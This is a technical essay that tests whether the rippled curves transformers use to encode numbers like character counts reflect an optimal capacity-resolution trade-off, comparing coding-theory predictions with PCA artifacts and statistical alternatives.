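# Testing trade-off explanations of rippled number codes in transformers

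## What is a rippled number code, and why is it thought to be a compromise?

In a rippled number code, a neural network stores a number, such as a position in a text, as a point on a curve that winds back and forth through several dimensions. Researchers have found such curves in transformers, the type of network behind large language models, for the position of a token (a word or piece of a word), the years of the 20th century, and the number of characters so far in a line. One explanation is that the winding is a compromise, because the network has few dimensions available for any one number but still has to keep neighboring values apart.

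### Counting characters

Much of the text that language models train on has a fixed line width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. To predict where a line breaks in such text, a model has to track the number of characters since the last newline. The input doesn't include this count. It contains only one integer per token, so the model has to compute the count from what it has learned about token lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this for counts from 1 to 150.

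At each token, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. The state of the list at one token after one layer is an *activation vector*, a point in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions. When the model is 42 characters into a line, something in that vector presumably represents 42, mixed in with the word's meaning, its grammar and much else. Averaging the vectors from many tokens at which the count is 42 isolates the count, because whatever is unrelated to it averages out to about the same value as it does for 41 or 97. Doing this for every count gives 150 average vectors, which form the *mean-activation curve* when placed in order of count. The broader term *scalar code* refers to all the activation vectors that the model uses for the number's values.

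*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the usual way to look at such a curve. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Each direction, called a principal component, has a share of the total variance, and each count has a coordinate on it. *Cosine similarity* compares two vectors by their angle alone. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A *similarity matrix* lists the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of values. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, with weights fitted to bring the sum as close as possible to the number. Its score, R², is the share of the number's variance that the sum recovers.

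A probe of this kind reaches an R² of 0.985 on Haiku's residual stream. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model keeps the count on a straight scale, like a thermometer's, because a weighted sum can straighten a curve that bends in enough different directions.

### One direction, 150 directions, or a curve

On a straight scale, count *v* gets the vector *v*·δ·**u**, where **u** is a fixed direction and δ is the step between neighbors. A probe reads this code perfectly. But δ has to exceed the noise, and the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers work poorly with such a wide range of lengths, partly because their layers normalize, meaning that they rescale each activation vector to a standard length before using it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a straight line normalized onto a sphere covers an angle of at most π, or 180 degrees.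 In the best case, with 150 counts spread evenly over that angle, neighbors are about 1.2 degrees apart.

The straight scale is also awkward to compute with. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens, compares vectors by their inner product. For two numbers on a line, the inner product is proportional to the product of the numbers, so it grows whenever either number grows. The model has to detect when the character count comes close to the line width, but the inner product does not peak there.

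At the other extreme, each count gets its own direction, at right angles to the other 149. Every pair of values is then equally far apart (√2, for vectors of length 1), so resolution is excellent. A probe can also read the count by giving direction number *v* the weight *v*. This code is ruled out mainly because it uses 150 dimensions for one quantity, in a space that must also hold everything else the model represents about the text. Networks do seem to limit their use of right angles. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a Bau Lab course page, notes that even vectors for apparently independent features are in general not orthogonal. The equal distances are also a defect, because 42 is then no more like 43 than like 142, and a model that miscounts by one character produces a vector at right angles to the correct one.

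Bending the line into a circle lets all 150 vectors have the same length in only two dimensions, with neighbors 2.4 degrees apart. If the curve goes around the circle five times, neighbors are 12 degrees apart, but count 1 coincides with counts 31, 61, 91 and 121. Something has to separate the turns, such as a coordinate that increases slowly, which makes the curve a helix, or more circles with other frequencies. Either way, the curve gets longer while staying near the origin, but it needs more dimensions.

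### The claim and its two halves

The trade-off explanation generalizes from this. Gurnee and colleagues argue that, for a number between 1 and *N*, *N* orthogonal dimensions are wasteful and a single dimension is not expressive enough, so models use a curve in *d* dimensions, with *d* above 1 and far below *N*. They say rippled curves "optimally trade off" capacity (roughly, the number of dimensions) against the distinguishability of the values. Their main argument that the trade-off is optimal starts from a table of desired similarities in which each value resembles only its neighbors. They keep only the eigenvectors of that table with the largest eigenvalues (*low-rank truncation*). This gives the closest approximation that fits into a few dimensions, and that approximation ripples.

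The trade-off between resolution and capacity doesn't explain how a later layer gets the number back out. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had earlier suggested, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), that it probably helps a model if later layers can read a feature with a linear function and little noise. This is hard on a curve, because the vectors for nearby points are almost parallel by construction. Olah suspected that networks therefore embed such curves in more complicated ways than their topology requires, in order to get the distances between points right. If he is right, anyone who plots the first few principal components, sees a clean shape and dismisses the rest as noise may be dismissing the components that make those distances right.

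Resolution and *linear readout*, the recovery of the number by one weighted sum, favor slightly different curves. Winding improves resolution at a fixed length, whether or not any coordinate rises steadily from 1 to 150. For linear readout, a steadily rising coordinate is the most direct solution, although a set of waves at different frequencies can replace it. A code under both pressures would plausibly have both ripples and a slope, as a helix does.

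Gurnee and colleagues also use linearity in a second sense, separate from readout, as a requirement on what linear *operations* do to the whole curve. A linear map can rotate a curve that has two or more dimensions. An attention head can therefore slide the curve for the character count along the curve for the line width until the two line up at a chosen offset, and the inner product then peaks just before the line runs out. Besides the truncated table, the researchers simulated points on a sphere that attract their neighbors and repel all others, and got rippled curves. They note that no linear map slides generic curves of this kind along themselves, whereas one does for Haiku's curve, so packing alone does not explain everything about that curve.

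### What there is to measure

Testing the explanation requires quantities for which its predictions could be wrong. Three such quantities can be measured from a mean-activation curve. All three require the same preparation, which is to fix a layer, average the activations for each value, subtract the overall mean and run PCA on the resulting vectors.

*Ripple frequency* is the number of cycles that a component completes over the whole range of values. It can be measured by plotting the component's coordinate against the count and counting the waves. A clean wave crosses its average twice per cycle, so half the number of crossings is a reasonable estimate. A Fourier transform also works if the cycles are equally long, but they may not be. In Haiku, the features that respond to particular counts respond to wider ranges later in the line. Similar stretching of the cycles would make a single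 period fit poorly without changing the number of cycles.

*Dimensionality* is the number of principal components needed to capture a stated share of the curve's variance. For Haiku, six components reach 95 percent. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, made the same measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model with public weights, where three components reach 96.8 percent. These figures describe averages, but *resolution*, the smallest difference in value that can be told apart above the noise, also depends on how far individual tokens scatter around the curve. The scatter is considerable in Haiku, where probes that pick one of the 150 counts have a root-mean-square error of about five characters.

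The *monotone component* is the part of the code that only rises or only falls with the number, measured as a share of the curve's variance. In the Llama curve, two of the three leading principal components rotate as the count grows and the third rises almost monotonically, so the monotone component is the third one's share of the variance. PCA can choose axes that don't line up with a trend and so spread it over several of them, so the coordinates need inspection before adding up shares.

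A straight-line fit and a probe's R² are both unreliable measures of a curve's monotone component. A circle traversed once has no monotone component, yet a straight line accounts for 30 percent of its variance. A probe's R² can also be high whether the monotone component is large or absent. On the same circle, the best weighted sum of the coordinates recovers 61 percent of the variance of the number. Adding a circle with two cycles raises this to 76 percent, and adding a third circle raises it to 83 percent. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in word embeddings, the vectors that simple language models assign to words, where each additional frequency made the linear decoding of historical years more accurate.

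### Ripple and ringing

Gurnee and colleagues report a second kind of oscillation, in the similarities between the vectors for different counts. The vector for count 60, for example, is very similar to those for nearby counts, has negative similarity to those further away, and has positive similarity again to those further still. This pattern appears in the similarity matrix as faint stripes parallel to the diagonal. It is called *ringing*, after the transient oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing. A *ripple*, by contrast, is an oscillation of the curve's coordinates as the number increases.

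When all vectors have the same length, ringing requires ripples, but ripples can occur without ringing. If every coordinate only rises or only falls, the distance between two values' vectors can only grow as the gap between the values widens, so their similarity can only shrink and cannot ring. The table of desired similarities described above, when its values lie on a circle, gives an example of ripples without ringing. Before any truncation, its vectors use as many as 150 dimensions and their principal coordinates are sine and cosine waves, yet their similarity drops to zero and stays there. Ringing appears when truncation removes the fast waves that had been canceling the slow ones at a distance. Observing ripples is therefore weaker evidence for a squeeze on dimensions than observing ringing would be.

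### Where the idea came from

The optimality claim follows several earlier findings. In May 2023, Olah and Joshua Batson described a toy network that had to store many features spaced around a circle (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2023). They varied how finely the network had to resolve the features, called the result "emergent discretization," and warned that at the finest scale it might be a failure of optimization. (A ripple is an *optimization artifact* if it exists because of how training proceeds, even though a code without it would do as well or better.) Two months later, a blog post showed that the position vectors GPT-2 learns lie on a helix. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) connect these findings in the January 2026 archival version of their paper. They credit Olah with predicting ripples and Liv Gorton with observing them in an image-recognition network in 2024, and they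 count the GPT-2 result among the earliest observations of ringing and of a rippled helix.

In Haiku, however, Gurnee and colleagues found the curve first and then explained it with simple models that reproduce its appearance. They set the number of dimensions to six in the simulation on a sphere, so the simulation does not predict the dimensionality. They also chose the width of the attracting neighborhood to match the error of their probes.

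The rival *data-statistics explanation*, that ripples reproduce the pattern of which values occur together in the training text, has met a higher standard. Karkada and colleagues derive the amplitude and frequency of every component from these co-occurrence patterns before comparing the result with the vectors in real models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to symmetries other than translation along a line or a circle. If the trade-off explanation is correct, we should be able to derive similar predictions from the range of values, the noise and the number of dimensions available, before running PCA.

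Such predictions would be useful. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving activations along a curve of this type changed a language model's output smoothly. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, a small model that predicts images of a car on a hill produced garbled pictures when its activation was moved in a straight line between two positions. Todd and colleagues trained Llama's character-count curve toward an ideal helix, with no training signal from the model's output, and the model's average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. They could choose that target because earlier work had described the helix and they had confirmed it in Llama. A theory that correctly predicted the frequencies, dimensionality and slope would supply the target for numbers whose curves nobody has looked at yet.

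## What does the trade-off explanation predict in numbers?

For codes made of sine and cosine waves, each of the trade-off's three pressures (resolution, few dimensions and linear readout) leads to a short formula. The formulas partly conflict, since resolution alone favors fast waves while the argument from a truncated similarity matrix favors slow ones.

### Speed along the curve

The simplest rippled code is a set of circles, each in its own pair of dimensions. The code places a number *x* on circle *j* at the point (*A*ⱼ cos ωⱼ*x*, *A*ⱼ sin ωⱼ*x*), where *A*ⱼ is the circle's radius and ωⱼ is the angle the point turns through when *x* increases by 1. If the point goes around the circle *k* times over *N* values, then ωⱼ = 2π*k*/*N*.

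Since cos² + sin² = 1, each circle adds *A*ⱼ² to the squared length of the vector, whatever *x* is. Differentiating the coordinates gives the speed, which is roughly the distance the vector moves when *x* increases by 1. The results are:

- squared norm = Σ *A*ⱼ²
- squared speed = Σ *A*ⱼ²ωⱼ²

The frequencies appear only in the second formula, so doubling all of them doubles the speed without changing the norm. This suits a network that normalizes its vectors.

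The gain in resolution from the extra speed depends on the noise. Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013), in *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, studied this kind of code for sending a continuous signal over a noisy channel. For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with little noise, they give the mean squared error as σ²/*L*², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and *L* is the length of the curve. For *N* counts, the typical error is therefore *N*σ/*L* counts.

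A straight scale does badly by this measure. When its vectors are normalized to length 1, it is at most π (about 3.1) long, while one trip around a circle is 6.3 long. With 150 counts and σ = 0.1, the typical error is 4.8 characters for the straight scale and 2.4 for the circle. Combining three circles of equal radius, with 1, 2 and 3 cycles, gives a curve 13.6 long and reduces the typical error to 1.1 characters.

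The speed can also vary along the curve. When numbers are not evenly distributed, Campello and colleagues make the speed proportional to the cube root of each value's frequency. If count 120 were eight times rarer than count 20, the curve would move half as fast at 120 as at 20. The trade-off explanation could therefore account for the wider ranges that Haiku's features respond to later in the line. Anyone who knew how often each count occurs in the training text could check this.

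### When distant values come too close

The error formula fails once the noise can move a vector onto a different part of the curve. Campello and colleagues therefore look for long curves whose turns stay far apart, but these goals conflict. Two equal circles with a total squared norm of 1 form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with an area of 2π², or about 19.7. When a curve winds evenly around this torus, its length times the gap between adjacent turns equals the area, so doubling the length halves the gap.

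A third circle gives the curve another direction to wind in. For turns 0.5 apart, the greatest possible length is about 39 with two circles and about 220 with three. The curve can be longer because the extra dimensions let it use high frequencies without running into itself.

Calculated errors for a few codes show where the limit lies. The calculation uses 150 counts, circles of equal radius, vectors of length 1, σ = 0.1, and a decoder that picks the nearest point on the curve. Errors are root-mean-square values in characters, with 150 and 1 treated as neighbors on closed curves.

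| Cycles on each circle | Dimensions | Curve length | Error if the decoder never picks a wrong turn | Error including wrong turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (a normalized straight scale at best) | 2 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 22.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 and 7 | 4 | 38.2 | 0.4 | about 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The code with 5 and 7 cycles has the longest curve and the largest total error. Most of that error comes from rare mistakes in which the decoder is off by about 63 characters. The code's vectors for counts 63 apart are only 0.51 apart, so about one time in a hundred the noise pushes a vector closer to the wrong turn of the curve.

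The code with 3 and 4 cycles poses the bigger problem for the trade-off explanation. It has no slow wave, yet its error is half that of the code with 1 and 2 cycles, with the same four dimensions and the same norm. If resolution per dimension were the only goal, a network at this noise level should skip the slowest frequencies. Something besides resolution must therefore explain a code that starts with the slowest wave and adds faster ones.

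The closed curves in the table are also poorly suited to a quantity like the character count, because they put 1 and 150 next to each other. Campello and colleagues' decoder sometimes mistook one end of the range for the other for the same reason, so they used only part of each closed curve. In their examples, 70 to 80 percent of the curve was suitable. A network that counts characters should likewise leave its curve open and lose some resolution as a result.

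### How the best frequency depends on noise

A model from neuroscience gives the balance between small errors and wrong turns as a formula. Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2022), in *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons*, start with a large layer of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of values, in a bell shape of width *w*. Random connections lead from this layer to a small layer of *N* neurons. The smaller *w* is, the more wildly the responses in the second layer go up and down as the value changes. For a value between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is approximately

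2*w*²η²/(*RN*) + *c*/(*w*√(2π*N*)) · (1 + *R*/2η²)^(−*N*/2)

where *R* is the variance of each neuron's signal, η² is the variance of its noise and *c* is a constant of order 1. The first term covers small errors, and it shrinks as the curve gets more irregular. The second covers wrong turns, and it grows.

The best width, which minimizes the sum, falls exponentially with the number of neurons. When the noise variance is half the signal variance, the best width halves with about every six neurons added. More noise makes it larger, except when there are only a handful of neurons. Applied to a rippled code, this means ripples should get faster with more dimensions and slower with more noise in the same dimensions.

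In Blanco Malerba and colleagues' model, however, each new neuron adds its own signal variance, so the total signal grows with *N*. A transformer that normalizes its vectors has a fixed total to divide among its dimensions. If the total is fixed at *P* = *RN*, the last factor in the formula levels off at exp(−*P*/4η²) as *N* grows. At a fixed norm, then, adding dimensions eventually stops helping, and the noise level determines the limit.

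The trade-off explanation also predicts that ripples should not occur in a code with few dimensions and heavy noise, so finding one there would count against it. In simulations, Campello and colleagues found that a plain straight code was a good choice only when the noise was very strong. Blanco Malerba and colleagues used noise levels from the motor cortex of monkeys and a three-dimensional hand position, and found that straight responses did better than irregular ones up to about 40 neurons.

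### Keeping only a few waves

The truncation argument starts instead from the table of desired similarities. For values on a circle, the desired similarity between two values depends only on the gap between them and has a narrow peak at a gap of zero. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, and each eigenvalue is the strength of its wave in the desired profile. Truncation to *d* dimensions keeps the *d* strongest waves.

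A narrow peak contains slow and fast waves in almost equal strength, with the slow ones slightly ahead. For odd *d*, truncation therefore keeps the constant, which is one dimension in which all the vectors have the same coordinate, and the (*d* − 1)/2 slowest frequencies, each of which takes two dimensions. If the waves it keeps have exactly equal strength, the similarity between two values at a gap of Δ is

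sin(π*d*Δ/*N*) / (*d* sin(πΔ/*N*))

This is 1 at a gap of zero and first reaches zero when *d*Δ/*N* = 1, that is, at a gap of *N*/*d*.

Ringing comes from how the waves add up. At a gap of zero, they all peak. As the gap grows, they drift out of step, the fastest first, and they cancel exactly at a gap of *N*/*d*. Just beyond that, most of them are negative. At still larger gaps, some come back into step and the similarity rises again. For *N* = 150 and *d* = 5, the calculated similarity is zero at a gap of 30, −0.25 at 44, zero again at 60 and 0.20 at 75.

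| Dimensions kept, *d* | Fastest wave (cycles) | First zero (gap in counts) | First zero after subtracting the mean | Lowest similarity | Height of the first rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 38 | −0.33 | none |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 25 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 19 | −0.23 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 4 | 17 | 15 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

With three dimensions, there is no ringing on a circle because the similarity only falls with distance, reaching −0.33 at the opposite side. With five or more, adding dimensions moves the ringing closer to the peak but barely makes it shallower, if the desired peak is much narrower than *N*/*d*.

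Subtracting the overall mean, as PCA does, removes the constant. This moves the first zero to *N*/(*d* + 1) and, for *d* = 5, lowers the minimum similarity from −0.25 to −0.56. A comparison with a real model has to use the predictions that match whether the researchers subtracted the mean from their vectors.

The *N*/*d* rule also depends on the kept frequencies having equal strength. If the desired similarity falls steadily from 1 to zero over a gap of 15 counts, the two frequencies kept at *d* = 5 differ slightly in strength, and the first zero is at 31 instead of 30. If it falls over 30 counts, the first zero is at 36. The rule is accurate for sharp peaks but underestimates the gap to the first zero for broad ones.

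Character counts lie on an open range, where the eigenvectors are only approximately waves. Their frequencies rise in steps of about half a cycle, whereas on a circle the waves come in pairs at whole numbers of cycles. Six principal components should therefore reach about three cycles in both cases, but the slowest wave on an open range makes only half a cycle from one end to the other, so it only rises or only falls.

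This matters for the monotone component, because truncation produces one without any pressure for linear readout. If six principal components were equally strong, the monotone one would hold a sixth of the variance, or 17 percent. Only a larger share would suggest that the network is also making the number easy to read. (The theory based on co-occurrence statistics predicts a slow wave of this sort as well.)

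### Recovering the number with a weighted sum

On a closed curve, a weighted sum of waves has to imitate a sawtooth, which climbs steadily and then drops from 150 back to 1. A sawtooth contains every frequency, and frequency *n* accounts for 6/(π²*n*²) of its variance. Without noise, the best R² for a code with frequencies 1 to *K* is therefore

R² = (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*K*²)

which gives the 61, 76 and 83 percent mentioned earlier for one, two and three circles. The sudden drop makes progress slow. Reaching 0.985, the score of the linear probe on Haiku, would take about 40 frequencies and so about 80 dimensions.

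An open range has no drop to reproduce. A single half-cycle cosine, which is close to a straight line except where it flattens at both ends, gives an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. This nearly equals Haiku's score, but only by coincidence, because the Haiku probe used the whole residual stream, including noise. Still, the cosine's R² shows that a score in this range doesn't require a straight scale or many dimensions.

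The probe's R² also doesn't measure how large the half-cycle wave is. If that wave holds 1 percent of the curve's variance instead of all of it, the probe multiplies it by a weight ten times as large and gets the same R². *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes this point about representations in general. A high R² is equally consistent with the variable spanning the network's main directions of variance or lying along a line that carries very little of it.

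Linear readout depends on the size of the monotone half-cycle wave because of noise. Let *V* be the variance of the wave. With noise of variance σ² in its coordinate, the best R² from that wave alone is 0.986 · *V*/(*V* + σ²). To reach 0.95, *V* has to be about 27 times σ². For vectors of length 1, the wave then takes up 27 percent of the squared norm if σ = 0.1, and 7 percent if σ = 0.05. The need for linear readout therefore predicts the wave's size relative to the noise. The wave's share of the variance then depends on how much norm is left for the ripples.

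The weights that give an R² of 0.986 still leave errors of up to 14 characters at the ends of the range, compared with a typical error of 5. Adding a wave with one and a half cycles raises R² only to 0.998 but cuts the error at the ends to about 7. Ripples can therefore help linear readout by correcting the curvature of the slowest wave. For a model that has to decide whether a word still fits on the line, errors near the end of the range may matter more than R².

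### Scatter around the curve

These formulas treat noise as equally strong in every direction. In a real network, the vectors for count 42 vary with the words, grammar and subject of the text, and this variation is stronger in some directions than in others. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) develops a theory for this case, treating the vectors for each value as a cloud. A linear readout succeeds if one set of weights maps every vector in every cloud to within a tolerance ε of the correct number.

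To measure how easily a network's code allows this, they project the clouds at random into fewer and fewer dimensions. The *critical dimension* is the smallest number of dimensions in which a successful readout exists for at least half of the projections. The *regression capacity* is the number of values divided by the critical dimension, so a higher capacity means a later layer needs fewer dimensions to read the number.

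For single points in random positions with unrelated labels and zero tolerance, the capacity is 1, so 150 values would need 150 dimensions. A larger tolerance raises the capacity. Clouds lower it when they extend in more directions or are wider relative to the spread of their centers. A large component shared by all the centers doesn't raise the capacity, because it doesn't distinguish one value from another.

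The vectors and the numbers in a rippled code both change smoothly, so the code is far from random and can use far fewer dimensions than one per value. Without scatter, the half-cycle wave recovers every count from 1 to 150 to within about 9 characters in a single dimension, if the weights minimize the largest error instead of the average one. For a tighter tolerance, the code needs either faster waves or a straighter slope. Scatter raises the requirement further.

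The formulas that Slatton and colleagues derive for random clouds therefore don't apply directly to a character count. The researchers also give a version that takes recorded activity as it is. They tried it on recordings from macaques looking at objects of varying size and position, and sorted each quantity into five intervals. The critical dimension fell from the raw pixels to visual area V4 and again to the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. The same calculation on a language model, with a tolerance of a few characters, would show how many dimensions a later layer needs to read the count. Repeating it without the faster waves would show whether those waves help.

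*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits several functions of a variable and gives each its own R² on test data, which is more specific than a single overall R². For a truncated code, R² should be high for every wave up to the fastest one kept and then drop abruptly. These scores need to be computed on held-out values because a probe can overfit. When Karkada and colleagues decoded years from word embeddings, the training error fell to zero once the number of components equaled the number of training years, and the test error peaked at that point.

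### Optimal for what?

The truncated table is optimal in the sense that no other set of vectors in *d* dimensions reproduces the desired similarities with a smaller total squared error. This is a theorem, but it takes the desired similarities as given, and much of the result depends on them.

If each value should be at right angles to all others, every wave has the same eigenvalue, so there is no basis for keeping the waves with 1 and 2 cycles over those with 3 and 4, or 40 and 41. Truncation favors slow waves only because neighbors are required to resemble each other. That resemblance limits the damage from small miscounts but lowers resolution, which requires neighbors to be far apart. A table of desired similarities fixes the balance between the two in advance, so the truncated code cannot explain why the balance is where it is.

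Total squared error is an odd measure of success for a model that breaks lines. With 150 values on a circle, only 300 of the 22,350 ordered pairs of different values are immediate neighbors. Truncation therefore mostly fits the zeros at long distances. Some errors at those distances may have little effect on the model's output, because attention suppresses weak matches, as Gurnee and colleagues note, but confusing 48 with 50 characters may cause a line-breaking error.

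The number of dimensions, *d*, is another input. The truncation argument gives the best code for any *d* but does not determine *d*. A full account of a trade-off would derive *d* from the value of what else the network could have stored in each dimension.

Gurnee and colleagues have shown that ripples are the best solution to a problem they chose, and that Haiku's curve resembles that solution. The resemblance is weak evidence for the trade-off explanation, because any table in which similarity depends only on the gap between numbers produces waves, whatever the reason for the similarities. The most important limitation is that they have not shown that the rippled curve minimizes the model's own loss, which is the next-token prediction error that training reduces. Showing this would require comparing the loss under different curves, with the later layers adapted to each.

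### Which way each quantity should move

Predicting exact values would require knowing the noise and the penalty for each added dimension. Predicting the directions of change requires less information, but it assumes that the norm is fixed and that the code fills its frequencies from lowest to highest.

| Change | Fastest ripple | Dimensionality | Gap at which similarity first reaches zero | Monotone component's share |
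|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dimensions available | more cycles | higher | smaller | smaller |
| Finer resolution required | more cycles | higher | smaller | smaller, unless linear readout must also improve |
| More noise, same number of dimensions | fewer cycles | same or lower | larger | larger |
| More noise, same resolution required | more cycles | higher | smaller | no clear direction |
| Longer range, same resolution in counts | more cycles | higher | about the same | no clear direction |

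Noise has two rows because its effect depends on whether the number of dimensions or the resolution is fixed. If the network has no spare dimensions, more noise should lead to slower ripples and larger errors. If the resolution has to stay the same, more noise requires a longer curve and more dimensions to hold it. In a code with frequencies 1 to *K*, the *K* needed is roughly proportional to σ*N* divided by the allowed error. At σ = 0.1, for example, three circles give an error of 1.1 characters, and halving that error takes seven circles. Someone could fit the explanation to either faster or slower ripples in a noisier model after seeing the result, so a fair test has to establish first whether the resolution stayed the same.

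The last row is easier to test, because a researcher can find quantities with different ranges inside one model. Gurnee and colleagues already use this reasoning to explain why Haiku represents the number of characters remaining in a line in fewer dimensions than the number of characters so far. The number remaining covers a shorter range.

The gap at which similarity reaches zero is the tightest numerical check, because the predicted value, *N*/*d*, has no adjustable constant and researchers can measure the gap and *N*/*d* separately. A match would confirm that the code consists of the slowest *d* waves at about equal strength. It would not show why the network has this code, because vectors that copy co-occurrence statistics would also reach zero similarity at *N*/*d* if they had the same waves. A clear mismatch would count against only the truncation argument, since the code might still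 be a good compromise of another kind, such as one with 3 and 4 cycles.

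## Would ripples appear without any trade-off?

Ripples could appear for at least two other reasons. PCA turns almost any smooth, ordered set of vectors into waves, whatever produced the vectors. Word statistics can also give simple language models rippled curves, even with unlimited dimensions. Both facts rest on the same mathematics as the truncation argument, so we can't use a wavy PCA plot to tell the three explanations apart. The rate at which variance falls from one component to the next and the presence or absence of ringing in the similarities are more informative.

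### Why smooth data look wavy

If 150 vectors are arranged in order and each is similar to its neighbors, the largest differences are between vectors far apart in the order, so the first principal component usually runs from one end to the other. The second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, and the slowest-varying pattern left separates the middle from both ends. Coordinates on the third component cross their average three times, those on the fourth cross four times, and so on. Plotted against the order, the coordinates on the first four components look like waves with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 cycles.

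On a circle, as in the truncation argument, the waves are exact if similarity depends only on the gap between numbers. Multiplying such a similarity matrix by a wave replaces each point of the wave with a weighted sum of the points around it, using the same weights everywhere. This changes only the wave's height, so the wave is an eigenvector. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for physical systems in which every lattice site is equivalent. In those systems, PCA amounts to computing the average strength of each Fourier wave.

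Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, named these patterns and traced them to two common properties of data, smoothness and small shifts. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a short derivation for shifts. Suppose every neuron has the same bell-shaped response *z*(*t*), but neuron *i* responds slightly early, by τᵢ. Its response is approximately *z*(*t*) + τᵢ*z*′(*t*), multiplied by the neuron's own strength. PCA therefore finds the bell and then its derivative, which is positive and then negative. Higher-order terms add higher derivatives, which swing more times, although no neuron oscillates.

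Something similar may be true of Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the character count, each of which rises and falls once along the line. The features reconstruct the mean-activation curve closely, so the curve's principal coordinates can ripple without anything in the model rising and falling repeatedly.

A random walk is a more extreme case. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. Any two steps are then nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them. They proved that the *k*th principal component is a cosine with *k*/2 cycles and that, for a long walk, it holds this share of the variance:

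6/(π²*k*²)

The first component therefore holds 61 percent and the first 12 hold 95 percent, even though the walk enters a new dimension with every step. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 dimensions, the coordinates matched the predicted cosines almost exactly. The result holds for almost any distribution of steps with an average of zero. (The same series gave R² for a set of circles earlier, but there it measured how well a weighted sum recovers the number.)

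A low PCA dimensionality for number codes therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is short of dimensions. If a network built its vector for 43 by adding an arbitrary new step to its vector for 42, the resulting curve would look compact and rippled too. A blog post, *the purposeful drunkard*, gives a similar warning about plots that follow activations from layer to layer. Each layer adds an update to the previous state, as a walk adds steps, and a random-walk pattern in such a plot means the researcher has found no pattern in the processing.

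### Horseshoes in voting records

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain how multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs the positions of points from a table of their distances, can make a straight line come out bent. They applied the method to 401 members of the US House of Representatives, using 669 votes from 2005. The distance *d* between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because small distances are more reliable than large ones, they replaced *d* with 1 − e^(−*d*), which levels off as *d* grows. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

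The model places the members at equal intervals on a line. Given the exact distances between all members, the method would recover this line. But once large distances level off, the ends of a straight line are too far apart to match the capped distances, so the points have to bend into further dimensions to bring the ends closer while keeping neighbors at the right spacing.

The same can happen to numbers in a neural network. If 10 and 90 are about as different as 10 and 140 for predicting text, their vectors can't lie on a straight scale, and PCA will show a horseshoe with faster waves in the later components. This explanation requires an order and a limit on how different two values can be, but not a shortage of dimensions.

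### How to check for an artifact

When all the components are kept, PCA only shifts and rotates the vectors, so it preserves every distance and doesn't bend anything. A truly straight scale has one component, so the ripples in Haiku's plot show that its curve occupies several dimensions. They don't show that the ripples serve a purpose, because a smooth curve with no purpose would produce them as well.

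The most direct control is to measure the distances or similarities between the original average vectors, without PCA. If the distance between two counts' vectors grows, shrinks and grows again as the gap between the counts widens, PCA can't be responsible. Gurnee and colleagues provide a version of this evidence for Haiku. Without using PCA, they trained a separate probe for each count and found faint extra bands in the probes' responses on both sides of the main one. But training probes to tell counts apart could exaggerate such bands, so the distances between the average vectors would be cleaner evidence.

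Random curves provide a baseline for the other measurements. One suitable choice is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a constant pull toward the center, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyze. Once the process has settled, the similarity between its positions falls exponentially with the number of steps between them. A researcher could generate many such curves with 150 points and the same distance between neighbors as the real curve, and run the same PCA on each. If the real curve has the same frequencies and variance shares as the random ones, those measurements aren't evidence for or against a trade-off.

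The random curves should not match the real one too closely. PCA depends only on the inner products between the vectors, so random curves with the same inner products would reproduce every PCA result. But shuffling the 150 vectors would destroy the smoothness, so even a smooth curve that serves no purpose would look special by comparison.

To test whether the waves come from noise, a researcher can compute the principal components from half of the texts and project the averages from the other half onto them. Waves that come from noise in the first half would disappear, but waves that come from smoothness would remain, because both halves contain the same smooth curve. Held-out texts are more useful for measuring short distances, which noise inflates. To estimate the squared distance between 42 and 43 without this bias, the researcher can compute the difference between their average vectors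 in each half and take the inner product of the two differences.

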